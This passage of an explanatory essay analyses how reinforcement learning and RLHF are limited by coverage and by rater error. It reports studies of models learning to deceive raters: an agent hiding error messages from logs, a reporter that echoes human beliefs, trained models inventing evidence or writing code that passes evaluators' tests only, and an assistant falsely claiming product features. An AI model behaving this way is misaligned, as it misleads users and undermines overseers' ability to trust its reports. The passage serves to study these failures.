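Rewarding the model only for complete solutions produced no improvement, because every attempt failed and the algorithm learns from differences between attempts. Rewarding it for the fraction of test cases passed helped somewhat, but full solutions remained below 0.01% of attempts. Training succeeded when it began with partial credit and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The base model almost never wrote a complete solution, but it did write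 programs that passed some tests, and these gave training enough to start from.

Other experiments suggest that the necessary starting points can be skills as well as partial solutions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. After training on the remaining puzzles, the model learned to produce the missing patterns, beginning with the three-number form. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that improvement depended on existing skills. When the starting model already had the component skills, the model trained with reinforcement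 learning stayed ahead of it even at 512 attempts. When the starting model had instead memorised the combined task, it matched the trained model within 32 attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why such gains are easy to miss in an average. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts will almost certainly be solved at least once in 256, so further training on it cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped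 solving a larger number. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Failing 256 times does not prove that an answer has zero probability. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 256 attempts about one time in 13. The Manufactoria result is stronger evidence, because 12,800 failures across the family imply an average success rate below about 0.02%. Even so, a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the practical question is whether training can reach the answer with a feasible amount of compute.

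Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to reconcile the two sides by varying the difficulty of the training problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or all of them, and measured pass@128:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
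| Hard | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |
| Easy | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |
| All | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |

Training on hard problems gave the best results on all three benchmarks, but the gains over the base model were only about a point or less, and the score on Minerva fell. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved steadily more problems that the base model could not, but overall pass@k fell because it forgot easier material. The base model has little to forget on unfamiliar tasks, which would explain why studies of new puzzles find that training expands the range of problems a model can solve, while studies of mathematics find that training shrinks it.

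There is still good evidence that much of the training only sharpens what the model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved every one within 64 samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Sharpening can also do harm. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when the correct answer is among the model's answers but in the minority.

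These studies suggest that training mostly makes existing answers more reliable, but can also reach complete answers that the base model practically never gives, provided the model already has the parts and something rewards progress towards the whole. This is a more limited claim than either "reinforcement learning creates new abilities" or "the base model is the ceiling". *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a task can be within reach even when complete solutions are absent, if the ingredients exist separately. If they don't, the model may need outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving models a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limits.

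Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the leading models, which have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. The experiments also used a correct checker. A program can count how many tests a half-working solution passes, but a rater training a model on an unfamiliar kind of work would have to recognise that one failed attempt is closer to success than another.

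### New labels as the policy moves

Preference training can improve gradually in the same way if raters keep judging what the current policy produces. Suppose the best answer appears once in 10,000 responses, and each round of training makes it ten times as common. After three rounds, it appears in one response out of ten, so raters see it often.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that, with a KL penalty, a better policy also provides better coverage of the best one. They measure coverage by the average ratio π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over responses from the best policy π*, and show that

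coverage of π* by π ≤ 1 + κ · [J(π*) − J(π)] / β

J is again the KL-penalized objective, and κ grows roughly in proportion to e^(2R/β) for rewards between 0 and R. As the gap in J closes, the coefficient approaches 1, its best possible value. This happens only because training includes a penalty. Without one, two policies can always give different answers of nearly equal quality, so that neither provides any data about the other's answer.

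With R and β both equal to 1, κ is about 9.3, so a policy whose objective is 0.1 below the best has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. With β at 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and the objective must be within about 2 × 10^−10 of the best before the bound falls to 2. The result establishes that coverage improves as the policy does, but not that a developer with a realistic penalty will have good coverage early on.

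Kim and colleagues calculate how far collecting new data during training reduces the number of comparisons needed. Let C be the coverage coefficient, ε the error the developer will accept, and R the distance from the reference policy to the target, measured in the model's parameters. In their setting, training on fixed data needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons. Online training needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), leaving out constants and some smaller factors. Poor coverage adds to the comparisons needed online only at the start of training. If C is one million, R is 10 and ε is 0.01, the formulas give about 10 billion comparisons offline and 7 million online.

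But the new labels still come from the same raters. Kim and colleagues note that if the source of feedback does not faithfully reflect the reward, the learned preferences converge to that source's preferences. If raters consistently prefer well-commented programs to sound ones, each round gives them more well-commented programs to approve, and online collection leads the model to the wrong policy in fewer comparisons.

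### When the best answer was never rated

All of this requires the policy to produce the answer, or something on the way to it, before a rater can judge it. A reward model can also score an answer that nobody has rated, if that answer combines features the model has already learned to value. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, each described by two features:

φ(y₁) = [1, 0]
φ(y₂) = [1/2, 1/2]
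φ(y₃) = [0, 1]

The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The reference policy gives each of the three responses with equal probability, but raters compare only y₁ and y₂. Song and colleagues print the reward weights as [10, 1], which would make y₁ the best response. Their conclusion that training correctly favours the unrated y₃ holds if the weights are reversed to [1, 10], which gives rewards of 1 for y₁, 5.5 for y₂ and 10 for y₃.

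The gap between the rated responses is 4.5 points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula raters prefer y₂ about 98.9% of the time. From enough comparisons, the learner can recover that gap. Moving from y₁ to y₂ lowers the first feature by a half and raises the second by a half, so for the move to add 4.5 points, the second weight must exceed the first by 9. Moving from y₂ to y₃ changes the features by the same amounts, so it must add another 4.5 points. The learner can therefore calculate that y₃ is 4.5 points better than y₂ and 9 points better than y₁, even though raters never judged y₃.

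With these rewards and β equal to 1, the best policy gives the unrated response, y₃, about 98.9% of the time, y₂ about 1.1% and y₁ almost never. Both responses in the data have become less likely, including the one that raters preferred. Song and colleagues use this to explain why DPO can improve a model even while it lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses in its data.

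They also simulated the effect with 100 responses and 16 features. The comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online method still raised the probability of the best response, because the rated responses together varied along all 16 features. But in their simulation with unrelated responses, DPO had nothing to guide it towards the good ones.

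The answer in the example was absent from the rated data, but the reference policy produced it a third of the time. A real reference policy may produce such an answer too rarely for training to find it.

### Measuring coverage by features

By the density ratio, y₃ has no coverage at all, since the policy gives it and the data never does. A more useful measure asks whether the data determines the weights on which its score depends. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the rated responses, a matrix that records how strongly each combination of features appears in the data. The feature coverage of a policy π is

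average of φ(x, y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x, y) over responses from π

A high score here means poor coverage, and a response gets one if it relies on a combination of features that is weak in the data. If half the data is y₁ and half is y₂, each of them scores 2 and y₃ scores 10. The score for y₃ is higher because errors grow with extrapolation. The predicted advantage of y₃ over y₁ is twice the estimated advantage of y₂ over y₁, so any error in that estimate doubles too. The score is still finite, whereas the density ratio is infinite because y₃ never appears in the data.

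Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so Kim and colleagues use a version that measures variation around the average. For a policy π, let V(π) be the covariance matrix of its features. The coverage of a new policy π′ by π is the smallest C for which

V(π′) ≤ C · V(π)

This means the features vary at most C times as much under the new policy as in the data, in every direction. In the three-response example, C is at most 4 for every policy.

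Kim and colleagues use this to recommend which responses to rate. In their second method, half of each batch comes from the current policy and the other half from a fixed design, chosen beforehand so that the responses spread out along all the features. This guarantees a small error after two rounds, and the number of comparisons needed does not depend on how well the reference policy covers the target. Raters spend some of their time on responses the model would rarely give, because comparing these provides information about responses it may give later. However, the method requires knowing the relevant features, and nobody has a complete list of them for a large language model.

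### Learning from ranked failures

Before anyone applied these ideas to language models, researchers had used them to train programs that outplayed their demonstrators. A program that imitates is usually no better than whoever it imitates. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from demonstrations, but in its standard form it looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well, so it has much the same limit.

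*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), by Brown and colleagues, introduced T-REX, a method that starts from a ranking of demonstrations, all of which may be poor. It looks for a reward that gives a higher total to each better-ranked demonstration, then trains an agent to maximize that reward. Suppose three recordings of a driving game show the car covering 100, 200 and 300 metres before it crashes. An agent trained to imitate them would crash at around those distances, but T-REX may learn from their ranking to reward distance, and so train an agent that drives for a kilometre.

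In Atari games, T-REX agents significantly outperformed the demonstrator. The method still worked when the rankings contained modest mistakes. It also worked without a human ranker, using another program's attempts as it learned the game and ranking later attempts as better. Brown and colleagues say the learned reward extrapolates beyond the best demonstration even when every demonstration is highly suboptimal.

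In this case, ranked examples did produce behaviour better than any of the examples. The method worked in games where the difference between a terrible attempt and a mediocre one was a good guide to the difference between a mediocre attempt and an excellent one. The demonstrators did not need to play well, but a person or an automated method had to rank their attempts roughly correctly.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

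A reward learned from rankings of beginners' chess games would mostly count pieces, because the player who loses fewer pieces in those games nearly always wins. Training on this reward could make a program play much better than the beginners, up to a point. But the reward would give a lower score to a master's sacrifice of a queen for a winning attack, because no beginner who lost a queen in those games got an attack in return.

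The same failure is easy to produce in the three-response example. Give every response a third feature, equal to 0 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, and add a fourth response

φ(y₄) = [0, 1, 1]

The third feature might be a technique that no earlier model used. If its true weight is 20, y₄ is worth 30 points and is by far the best response, but if the weight is −20, y₄ is worth −10 and is by far the worst. The comparisons between y₁ and y₂ look the same in both cases, however many there are. Because the data does not vary along the third feature, the matrix Σ has no inverse and the coverage coefficient for y₄ is infinite.

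In a simple linear model, training never changes the third weight from its starting value. If that value is zero, the learner gives both y₃ and y₄ 10 points, which is badly wrong for y₄ whether the new technique helps or hurts. A pessimistic learner also has no evidence about the technique but avoids y₄, so it avoids a loss of 20 points if the technique hurts and misses a gain of 20 if it helps.

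A related problem arises when features always vary together. If the longer answers in the data are also the more thorough ones, comparisons cannot show whether raters value length or thoroughness. A reward for length and a reward for thoroughness would agree on every rated answer, then disagree once the policy learned to write long answers with no substance. The relationship between a feature and the reward can also change outside the data. Raters who see only very short answers may reasonably prefer more detail every time, but a linear reward fitted to those preferences would keep rising with detail without limit. The three-response example assumed a linear reward, and two rated responses could not have tested that assumption.

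New labels can fix all of these cases if the policy sometimes produces the informative answers. A few comparisons between y₃ and y₄ would determine the sign of the third weight, and a few between long empty answers and short thorough ones would separate the two features. But raters must be able to notice the difference. If their choices do not depend on the third feature, comparisons between y₃ and y₄ split evenly, and the learner's estimate of its weight approaches zero, with less uncertainty as labels accumulate.

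## Well-covered answers that raters misjudge

Flaws that raters cannot notice are a separate problem from having too little data, and a short calculation shows how the two combine.

### Two sources of regret

Regret is the true reward that a developer loses by using the learned policy π̂ instead of the best policy π*. The split below is a short derivation made here, not a published theorem. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses and J_rater(π) their average rater reward, and leave out the KL penalty for simplicity. Adding and subtracting J_rater for both policies gives

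J_true(π*) − J_true(π̂) =
[J_rater(π*) − J_rater(π̂)]
+ [average of r_true − r_rater over responses from π*]
+ [average of r_rater − r_true over responses from π̂]

The first bracket, the estimation error, is how much worse π̂ is than π* by the raters' own standard. By Song and colleagues' argument, it is at most C√(2ε), where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. More labels and better coverage both lower this limit.

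The other two brackets add up to the judgement error, which is how far raters underrate the best policy's answers plus how far they overrate the learned policy's answers. Neither bracket contains C or ε. More labels may change which policy the learner picks, but not how raters judge that policy's answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives each of them a third of the time.

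| Answer | True reward | Rater reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brilliant | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Coverage is excellent, since no policy can make any answer more than three times as likely as it is in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer the wrong answer to the brilliant one about 60% of the time, and to the sound one about 57% of the time. With unlimited labels, the learner measures these preferences exactly and always gives the wrong answer. The regret is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the three brackets in its formula are −0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The first is negative because the learned policy is better than the best policy by the raters' standard.

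Training with perfect data reduced the average true reward from about 0.57, under the reference policy, to 0.1. The average rater reward rose from 0.67 to 0.9, so a developer who measured only the rater reward would see a large improvement.

The two mistakes do not matter equally, because regret depends only on which answer is rated highest. If raters valued the brilliant answer correctly but still overrated the wrong one, the brilliant answer would be rated 1.0 and the wrong one 0.9, so the regret would be zero. If they rated the wrong answer correctly but still underrated the brilliant one, the learner would choose the sound answer, for a regret of 0.4.

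A KL penalty limits the damage only by limiting how far training moves the policy. The policy's average true reward is about 0.50 with β at 1 and about 0.14 with β at 0.1. Pessimism doesn't help once there are enough labels, because the range of plausible rewards for each answer narrows to its rater reward.

Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same raters doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures only estimation error. The usual test can miss even corrupted labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted the training labels of reward models with up to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the standard measure, pairwise accuracy.

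The derivation treats the rater reward as fixed, which is generous to raters. Wu also asked people to compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and they missed 91% of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, so they would not average out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Both results suggest that the rater reward depends partly on whom a developer asks and how. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the judgement error by changing the procedure, though not by collecting more labels with the same one. Neither result measures how often raters get facts wrong.

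### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands, visit websites and edit files, while the rater reads only a summary or a log. This source of judgement error is easy to model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what RLHF learns in this situation.

In their model, a sequence of events s has a true return G(s), the total reward it earns. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s|o) about which events could have produced it. The rater then scores the observation by the average of G over that belief, and G_obs(s) is the score that s receives. Raters choose between observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, so they are ideal apart from their limited view. If a given sequence always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs and finds the policy that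 maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G.

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They use these to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference, which here is the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because raters overrate it more.
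- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but a lower J. It gives raters a more accurate picture of its good work, at a cost that outweighs the benefit.

Their main theorem is that when the RLHF-optimal policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not RLHF-optimal, the RLHF-optimal policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the RLHF-optimal one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows. This requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both. In the three-answer example, with the rater reward as G_obs, overestimation rises from 0 to 0.8 and underestimation falls from 0.5 to 0.

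Under the definition, a policy is "deceptive" if it causes false beliefs in the course of scoring well, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can add a short piece of code to a command to keep error messages out of the log. When the log shows no errors, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −5 points, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks the two explanations are equally likely gives the log without errors −3. Hiding the error then raises the rater's score by two points but lowers the true score by one, so RLHF trains the agent to hide it. Hiding would lower the rater's score only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

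More suspicion can also lead raters to reward the wrong behaviour. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces long output the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious of an empty log, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the long output. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

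A learner could try to correct for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of these examples by giving a learner the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The corrected learner found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because different return functions may produce identical feedback. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the rater's choices. A return function that gives an enormous reward for suppressing messages therefore fits every possible comparison if it gives a low enough value to the installation without suppression.

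### Correcting for what raters believe

A rater may also see everything and misunderstand it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extended the approach to this case. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training would reward putting the hand in front of the ball. Training that accounted for what the raters believed could instead reward grasping, which is what they wanted.

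Lang and Forré describe each behaviour by features, such as whether a program has a security vulnerability. Let λ(ξ) be the list of features that a behaviour ξ really has, and ε(o) the list that the rater believes is present in an observation o. The rater cares about each feature to some degree, given by a list of weights R. Then

true value of ξ = λ(ξ) · R
rater's score for o = ε(o) · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The learner knows the features, λ and ε, but not R. Their Theorem 2.11 says that the rater's scores determine the true value of every behaviour if each behaviour's real features are a linear combination of features that raters believed they saw:

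λ(ξ) = Z₁ε(o₁) + Z₂ε(o₂) + …

The true value of ξ is then the same combination of the rater's scores. The condition is sufficient, and it is also necessary unless the learner knows something about R in advance. It resembles feature coverage in Song and colleagues' example, where ratings of two responses determined the value of a third, but here the features that raters believe are present have to vary.

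In one of the paper's short examples, raters examine four programs and miss a vulnerability in one of them. Since they never believe they are looking at a vulnerability, their scores contain no evidence about the weight they give to vulnerabilities, and a reward for writing vulnerable code fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that raters do notice is enough to determine all the weights, even though they still miss the first vulnerability.

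Suppose that a program earns 4 points for being valid and loses 5 for having a vulnerability. Raters give 4 points to the valid program whose vulnerability they missed, and −1 to the one whose vulnerability they caught. A learner that detects the missed vulnerability can calculate the 5-point penalty from the other program's score and correct the first score to −1. A reward model trained directly on the scores would instead learn to penalize only the vulnerabilities that raters notice.

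This is encouraging for supervising models that surpass their raters, because raters can recognise each feature in easier work even if they miss it in the most difficult work. A person who can't find a data-loss bug in a million lines of code still knows that losing data is bad and can recognise such a bug in a ten-line program. If superhuman work combines familiar merits and faults in ways that are hard to see, easy examples might determine how much each one matters.

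Superhuman behaviour may have merits or faults that nobody has seen before, and a learner can't infer their weights from verdicts on ordinary programs. Two features may also be harmless separately but dangerous together, so the learner has to treat the pair as another feature. Twenty basic features already make 190 pairs, and raters would have to recognise enough of them to determine all the weights.

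The theorem also assumes that the learner knows which features each behaviour has and which ones the raters missed. A developer who knew that the first program contained a vulnerability could simply tell the raters. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has even a complete list of the features people care about. They prove that a richer belief model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but this is a proposal for experiments. A richer model also has more weights for the feedback to determine.

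Raters' beliefs about the agent's ability also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only for a driver who makes no mistakes. In a study, they found that changing what human raters believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. They also proved a limit on the resulting loss that depends on how far raters' beliefs are from the ideal ones. A rater who assumes that a highly capable model is as fallible as a person may therefore reject a plan that would work, because anyone else would be reckless to try it. The brilliant answer in the three-answer example could lose for this reason, even if the rater understood every step.

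The condition in Theorem 2.11 is therefore plausible for hidden examples of familiar faults, as long as somebody or something can identify them. It is much less plausible for completely new kinds of behaviour, and raters can't check which case they are dealing with.

### Truthful and human-imitating reporters

The AI model itself may contain the knowledge that raters lack. For example, a model that wrote a vulnerable program may contain information about the vulnerability, and a developer could try training it to answer questions about its work truthfully. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult.

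"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI can predict the effects of complicated actions, so its internal state may represent whether the diamond is still there, even when the video is misleading. The developer trains a second component, called a reporter, to read that internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People who watch the video provide the training labels.

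This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. One translates the AI's internal information into a truthful answer. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the video shows | Truthful reporter | Human-imitating reporter | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
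| A thief took it openly | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two cases the two reporters give identical answers, so the labels cannot favour either one, even with a million such cases. The reporters differ only in the third case, where people are wrong and the label favours the reporter that imitates them. Removing doubtful cases from the training data stops the labels from penalising the truthful reporter, but they still do not favour it over the imitator.

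The third case is in a rater blind spot, a set of cases in which raters give the same verdict whichever of two rival answers is true. The question is how a reporter trained on cases outside the blind spot behaves inside it.

Both reporters fit the labels equally well, so the result depends on which one the training process finds more easily. The truthful one might be simpler, because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is and the reporter only has to read it off. Imitating a person requires also working out how the video would look to them. But the AI may represent the world in a way that is hard to translate into human terms, while a model trained on human text already has plenty of information about what people believe. Imitation may become relatively easier as models become more capable and their internal representations become less like human concepts.

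Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods and found none that would reliably rule out the human-imitating reporter. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. A developer therefore cannot tell which reporter they have from its agreement with correct human labels, but this does not mean that training usually produces the imitator.

### Evidence from human evaluators

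The best-known experiment on people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

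For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against each of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, there was too little human data to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

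Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 experienced student programmers. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The researchers calculated how often the raters approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

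| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. When Wen and colleagues trained with the correct answers as the reward, correctness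 improved and the models misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later raised serious doubts about what caused these results. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reading model received only the beginning of each story during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and almost the only way it could raise its reward was to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

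Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose without a rise in accuracy. They then switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, so access to the full story mattered. But even with the shortened stories, a higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy, so the change of model or prompt also contributed.

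Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that shortening inputs is common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text.

The second argument has some force, since the theory is about raters who cannot check a claim. But it does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer. Few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer. The critique is also limited, because it repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and nobody measured whether people found those answers more convincing than before.

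The 2024 figures are still good evidence that training can produce wrong answers that fool real people who are trying hard to catch them, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. The corrected experiment suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong ones, being right is the easier way to score well. It is doubtful that the reward can make this distinction when the work is beyond the raters' ability. The original experiment may be the closer comparison for such work, even though its designers created the difficulty artificially.

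Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say that optimizing for the approval of ordinary users, rather than annotators, has already misled people in real products. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product included it, information that it did not, or no information either way. Training for immediate user satisfaction raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model claimed the feature was present from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed otherwise, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information.

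Another AI model classified these claims, so the figures measure how often the assistant misinformed customers, not how often customers believed it. Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had stopped reliably reporting the truth, but had not become much more confused about it. This is a small example of how training for approval can make what a model says differ from what it represents internally.

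The timing of a rating can matter as much as who gives it. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings made in hindsight, after a simulation of what followed. The model trained on immediate ratings scored higher for immediate satisfaction, but the model trained on hindsight ratings was actually more useful. Hindsight brings the rater reward closer to the true reward, but only for mistakes whose consequences appear before the rating is made. A customer finds out within a day that a television lacks a feature, but a security hole may stay hidden for years.

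## Lower bounds on what human judgements can teach

A lower bound is a level of error that no method can get below, provided certain assumptions hold. It therefore shows more than a failed attempt at training on human judgements, since a better method might still succeed with the same data. Several recent papers prove lower bounds for learning from human feedback, and some conclude that no number of labels can take a model past a limit set by its raters. The proofs are short enough to check step by step, and the conclusion holds in fewer situations than these papers suggest.

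### Two standards, one set of labels

Suppose a developer is training a model to decide which programs are acceptable. By one standard, a program is acceptable if it does what the user asked. A stricter standard also requires it to be free of a certain kind of security hole, which raters can't see. The standards differ on the 30% of programs that work but have the hole. Raters accept all of these programs, whichever standard is right.

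The labels are then the same under both standards, so the model learns the same thing either way. Its decision about each disputed program is wrong by one standard or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them is 15% or more. A million extra labels would not lower these bounds, because they would also be the same under both standards.

Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, proves the general version. Let f₁ and f₂ be two possible targets, meaning rules that give the correct label for every case, and let D be the share of cases on which they disagree. If the labels have the same distribution under both targets, then for every learner and any number of labels,

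max(error against f₁, error against f₂) ≥ D/2

This two-point floor is exact, because a learner can reach it by ignoring the labels and tossing a coin to choose between f₁ and f₂. It chooses the wrong one half the time and then errs on a share D of cases, so its average error is D/2 whichever is the target. The floor rises if more than two answers remain possible. A learner that guesses evenly among k answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, and Anahtarci proves that no learner can guarantee better. If four answers remain possible in 30% of cases, the floor is 22.5%.

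The lower bound on error applies to the worse of the two possibilities, which may not be the actual one. If the strict standard is right, a model that rejects every program with the hole makes no errors. It might reject them because of something it learned before preference training, and such prior knowledge is one way to get below the bound. But we cannot tell from the labels whether the model chose correctly.

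Anahtarci points out that good average accuracy does not rule out a floor either. If raters guess on 5% of cases and make mistakes on 1% of the rest, they are right about 96.5% of the time. Most developers would be happy with such labels, but they contain no information about the 5% of cases where the raters guessed.

Training can also make hard cases more common. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) calculates the effect of selecting cases in proportion to exp(λ · score), where λ is the strength of the selection. The share of hard cases grows whenever they score above average. If they start at 5% of cases and their score is higher than the others' by 2, their share rises to about 28% when λ is 1 and 74% when λ is 2. The two-point floor would rise from 2.5% to 14% and 37% respectively. Poor coverage and poor judgement make each other worse because optimization moves the policy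 towards answers that raters wrongly like.

Anahtarci's own application is to AI models that label data from ambiguous instructions. For example, a model told to label comments as toxic or safe may or may not count sarcasm such as "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic. Anahtarci gave such an instruction to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, with 100 inputs. For 29 of them, the model gave both labels a probability of at least 20%. After allowing for sampling error, this implied a floor of 8.4%. A paraphrase of the same instruction gave a floor of zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. The 8.4% therefore describes how one model reads one prompt, and Anahtarci does not offer it as a measure of human ambiguity. The two-point theorem doesn't depend on this experiment.

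### Noise averages out, but blind spots do not

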